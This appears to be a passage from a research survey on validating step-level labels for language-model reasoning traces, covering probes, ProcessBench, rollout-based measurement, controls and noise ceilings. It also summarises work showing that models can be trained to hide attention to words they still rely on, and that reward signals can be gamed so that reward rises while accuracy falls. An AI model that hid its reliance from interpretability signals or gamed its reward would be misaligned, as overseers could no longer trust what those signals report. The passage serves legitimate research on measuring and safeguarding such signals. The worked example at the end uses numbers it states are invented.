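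A reference can also be too broad. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model to predict whether the final answer would be right. Given one right and one wrong trace, the probe ranked the right one higher 81% of the time. The researchers then used rollouts to sort the wrong traces. The probe rated 47% of the traces that stayed recoverable throughout as probably right, compared with 81% of those in which a single step ended the model's chance of recovering. The respectable overall score didn't show that the probe missed most of the failures a step label is meant to find.

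*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a common reference for correctness labels. It collects 3,400 solutions by twelve models to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. Three experts with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the first wrong step in each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same verdict. About 30% of the solutions never got three matching verdicts and were left out, so the benchmark is weighted towards errors that experts can agree on.

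The benchmark's F1 score is a harmonic mean, so a labelling method that finds the exact error in 40% of flawed solutions and passes 80% of sound ones scores 53, while one that passes everything scores 0. The test can expose poor labels. For example, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low F1 for a reward model trained on pseudo-labels.

A high F1 doesn't show that a label identifies influential steps. Among ProcessBench solutions with right final answers, the share containing an error rises from 3.5% on grade-school problems to 51.8% on the hardest set. A perfect correctness label would find all those errors without showing whether they had any effect. ProcessBench could also give a low score to a label that identified influential steps perfectly.

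### Two similar steps with different effects

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a long geometry solution. At step 220, the model writes that the problem setup may contain an error and that it will check again. At step 305, it writes that the coordinates of point A may be wrong. Both steps begin "Alternatively, maybe", and a reader would probably rate them about equally important. But step 220 left the chance of reaching the model's eventual answer unchanged, while step 305, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

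Du and colleagues measured these chances with 50 rollouts at each step. Most of their results use the model's original final answer, right or wrong, as the outcome, so a high advantage means that the step moved the model towards that answer. They studied models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly with extended reasoning switched off, on 180 mathematics problems.

To find the steps that mattered, they used changepoint detection, which looks for places where a series moves from one level to another:

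1. They divided each trace into stretches where the chance stayed roughly level, and pooled the rollouts within each stretch. A penalty for every extra boundary kept false alarms to at most 2% of simulated flat traces.
2. They kept a boundary only if the jump was larger than 0.1 with at least 95% probability.
3. They discarded it if they couldn't pin the jump to a single step.

For advantage towards the original answer, 7,563 of 17,310 boundaries survived. Du and colleagues call the steps at the surviving boundaries consequential. The method's main weakness is handling gradual changes. In simulations, it wrongly credited a single step in 81% of climbs that took five steps, although such climbs seem uncommon in real traces.

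They then tested whether other language models could identify the consequential steps from the text. In the main test set, only 1.8% of the steps in the smallest model's responses were consequential, so random guessing gives an area under the precision–recall curve of about 0.02. The best of the judging models, which has 27 billion parameters, reached 0.065.

No judge could score 1, because the reference labels themselves contain sampling error. Du and colleagues estimated the highest realistic score by calculating advantages from half the rollouts and testing them against labels from the other half. This noise ceiling was about 0.6, nine times the best judge's score.

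Training helped more on responses with wrong answers than on those with right answers. Critics trained on measured values reached 0.28 to 0.30 on responses with wrong answers, about half the ceiling, but only 0.065 to 0.10 on responses with right answers, or 10% to 20% of it. The higher scores may partly reflect an easy pattern, since the decisive step in a wrong response is often the one that states the answer. Critics with 27 billion parameters did little better than those with 1.7 billion, though a much larger judge might do better.

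Agreement with judges shows only that a label matches how steps look to a reader. AttnPO used judges to select its heads, and it uses the heads' scores only on responses with right answers, where Du and colleagues' critics did worst. AttnPO's judges were looking for redundancy, not advantage, so their labels aren't necessarily wrong, but the heads still need to be compared with rollouts or another intervention.

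### Noise in the reference

As worked out earlier, an advantage has a standard error of about 0.10 when each position has 50 rollouts and the success rate is near one half. Errors of that size produce many false alarms over a long trace. Suppose none of a trace's 200 steps matters and the chance of success stays at one half. A trainer who flags every change larger than 0.20 will still flag about nine steps by chance. At the rate Du and colleagues found, a real trace of that length has about four consequential steps, so most of the flags could be false alarms even if the trainer caught all four.

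Adding rollouts at each position improves detection slowly. Du and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a jump of 0.1 between two neighbouring positions takes about 392 rollouts at each. Pooling rollouts across steps requires fewer at each position, because a level stretch of 25 steps already contains 1,250. They checked the benefit by selecting steps with half the rollouts and testing them on the other half. Between 97% and 99% of the steps found by changepoint detection passed again, compared with 10% to 36% of those found by testing each step separately.

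A noise ceiling also makes a low score easier to interpret. A score of 0.3 is half the achievable score if the ceiling is 0.6, but only a third if it is 0.9. If the ceiling is close to chance, the trainer can't use the reference to tell a good label from a bad one, and needs more rollouts before going further.

### Controls for position, wording and length

A label can agree with a good reference for uninteresting reasons. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested for several of these in *ROM*, which presents a detector that reads a model's hidden states and stops the reasoning once the model has solved the problem. The detector's training labels mark everything up to the end of the first correct solution as useful and everything after it as overthinking.

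The researchers first trained a simple probe on the 20 tokens before and after this boundary in 61 responses, holding out whole responses for testing. Guessing would score 50%.

| Information given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 85.9% |
| Hidden states, with boundaries swapped between responses | 48.5% |
| Position and response length only | 50.3% |
| Hidden states, with position removed | 86.4% |
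| Single tokens and pairs of tokens only | 63.4% |
| Hidden states, with this wording removed | 84.6% |

Wording explains part of the result, but the hidden states clearly contain information beyond it. A further control compared the ends of correct and incorrect attempts, which use similar closing phrases. The probe gave an average overthinking score of 0.80 after correct attempts and 0.36 after incorrect ones. This is the most convincing control because what the probe should detect differs between the two cases while the wording stays similar.

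The position control is weaker than it looks because all the tokens lie within 20 places of the boundary, so position could hardly have separated them. The full detector did learn a related shortcut. In 273 of its 284 training responses, the first attempt was correct, so a second attempt nearly always counted as overthinking. Even after Wang and colleagues removed the effect of token position, the detector scored later attempts above first ones 78% of the time. Adding examples in which a wrong attempt comes before a right one reduced this to 53%, close to chance. Of 15 real traces in which the model corrected itself, ROM then cut off two too early, down from ten.

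Controls need to be strong as well as varied. On the 8-billion-parameter model, Subhnil and colleagues' probe of the hidden states scored 0.81 at predicting the final answer, against 0.77 for a classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as the frequency of backtracking. This lead didn't count, because they had decided in advance to require at least 0.05. A simpler classifier on the same features scored lower, so using it as the control would have made the hidden states look more useful than they were.

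Probes for locating failures can do no better than a rule that uses only the length of a trace to pick a late step. On a 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to find the step that ended the model's chances of success failed to beat this rule in all ten runs.

Attention labels need the same controls, plus one for step length. A trainer can measure how well length alone predicts the reference, then compare steps of similar length and position.

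If the reference is a deletion test, the main control is to delete the same number of tokens at random. Removing the same number of steps isn't enough, as the experiments on step entropy showed. Wang and colleagues ran a similar control on two models by cutting the reasoning at fixed or random points while keeping as much text as ROM kept. Fixed cuts lowered accuracy by 4.8 to 15.0 points and random cuts by 7.2 to 19.6, whereas ROM raised it by 0.3 to 9.5. They also kept the full reasoning and then added ROM's instruction to answer. That changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.4 points, so the instruction doesn't account for ROM's larger gains.

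### New problems and new models

Steps from one trace share a subject, a style and a final answer, so the training and test sets should contain different problems. Nikankin and colleagues split their data by step, which didn't ensure this. Choosing heads, layers or thresholds also counts as training. For example, Zheng and colleagues set the cut-off for two reward models on the grade-school part of ProcessBench, so those models' scores on that part don't come from held-out data.

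Probes and head weights are usually specific to one model, so testing a labelling procedure on a new model means repeating it there and checking whether the resulting label is useful. ROM offers fairly good evidence that a procedure can transfer in this way. Wang and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of five models on one mathematics dataset, then tested it on held-out problems from that dataset and on four other benchmarks. Accuracy matched or exceeded that of uncut reasoning in 22 of the 25 combinations of model and test set, and responses were shorter in all 25.

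A pass/fail threshold can exaggerate a difference between models. Subhnil and colleagues trained another classifier to separate problems the model couldn't solve from problems where its reasoning went wrong. The classifier beat the best baseline by 0.055 on the larger model and by 0.049 on the smaller one. If the required lead is 0.05, it passes on the larger model and fails on the smaller one, although the two leads differ by only 0.006. A report should therefore give the size of the lead and its margin of error along with the pass or fail result.

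### Labels under training pressure

Training can break the connection between a signal and what it used to measure. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, did this deliberately. They trained classifiers with an extra penalty for attending to certain words:

penalty = −λ × log(1 − total attention to those words)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one task, the models labelled biographies as male or female, and the pronouns alone determined the right label. A recurrent network originally gave the pronouns 96.8% of its attention. With the penalty, their share fell below 0.000001%, yet accuracy stayed at 100%. Without access to the pronouns, accuracy was 63.3%, so the penalised network must still have been using them. BERT behaved similarly, with 99.9% accuracy and almost no attention to the pronouns.

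The recurrent network carried the information to neighbouring words before attention was applied. When the researchers set its remaining attention on the pronouns to zero, it still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. A simpler model, which couldn't move information between words, offset the pronouns' small attention weights by making their vectors longer. However, hiding attention made two of the smaller models much less accurate on film reviews.

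The penalty in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments acted directly on the attention weights. AttnPO and similar methods treat the attention score as a fixed number when they update the model, which removes the most direct way for training to hide it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding that a probe stayed largely reliable after training that used its score, as long as no gradient passed through the probe. AttnPO's head rankings also stayed stable, although this was measured only against judges' labels. So there is some reason to expect these labels to stay more reliable under training than Pruthi and colleagues' experiments suggest.

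Even so, a label can get worse when nobody is optimising it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a probe while the model trained on a coding reward. The original probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint raised the final score to 0.792, recovering about half the loss.

The clearest recent evidence that optimising a signal can do damage comes from confidence signals. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 1.7-billion-parameter model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. At first, it improved as much as a model rewarded for correct answers. Later, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. They also tried four rewards based on the model's certainty. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, and rewarding low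 entropy led to repetition. Even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. Training on 128 problems or fewer avoided the collapse for the 600 steps they tested.

On programming problems, accuracy can decline sooner. In one setting in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), accuracy under a reward for certainty peaked at 15.1% and fell to 12.8% by step 100. The meaning of a signal can even reverse. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) tracked entropy at critical tokens during training and found that the model ended up more certain in wrong responses than in right ones. A trainer who had validated low entropy as a sign of correctness at the start would by then be rewarding wrong responses.

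A rising label score is therefore no evidence that the label still works, so the trainer needs new traces and new reference measurements at several points during the run.

### A worked example

Suppose a trainer wants to give extra credit to the steps that most change the chance of a right answer. The proposed label is the attention each step receives from the final solution, averaged over three heads of a 7-billion-parameter model. The numbers that follow are invented.

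The reference uses 100 correct traces of 100 steps, each from a different problem. Running 50 rollouts from the start of each trace and 50 after every step takes 505,000 rollouts in total. Changepoint detection finds 200 consequential steps among the 10,000. The trainer then takes the 200 steps with the most attention and counts how many are consequential. A random selection of 200 steps would include about four consequential ones.

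Position alone finds 12, step length alone finds 8 and wording alone finds 16. A classifier that combines all three finds 20, so the trainer uses it as the control. Before testing the label, the trainer sets two requirements. The noise ceiling must be at least 100, and the label must beat the control by at least 20.

| Stage | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Size of a step's effect on the chance of a right answer | Pass |
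| Reference | Rollouts from the same model, scored for right answers | Pass |
| Noise | Half the rollouts find 120 of the steps identified by the other half | Pass |
| Controls | Attention finds 44, the control 20 | Pass |
| New problems | Attention finds 42, the control 19 | Pass |
| New model, with heads chosen again | Attention finds 27, the control 21 | Fail |
| After 200 training updates | Attention finds 41, the control 20 | Pass |
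| After 500 training updates | Attention finds 22, the control 19 | Fail |

The trainer can use this label on the original model for 200 updates, then choose the heads again and repeat the test. The trainer has no good reason to use it on the second model.

Even labels that pass the check need some caution. Of the 200 steps that attention selects on the first set of problems, 156 aren't consequential, so most of the extra credit would go to steps with little measurable effect. Some of the other 44 may have lowered the chance of success, so the trainer still needs another signal to tell whether a step helped or hurt.

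The table has no deletion test because the trainer isn't planning to shorten the reasoning. If that changed, the label would have to start again from the first stage, with accuracy after deletion as the reference and random deletion of equal length as the control.

Compute is the main practical obstacle. The five sets of measurements take about 2.5 million rollouts, while a GRPO run of 500 updates, with 128 questions and eight responses to each, generates only 512,000 responses. Retesting on 20 traces instead of 100 would cut the compute for each test by 80%. But attention would then lead the control by only about five steps, with a standard error of about three, so the trainer could no longer tell whether a label still beat the control.
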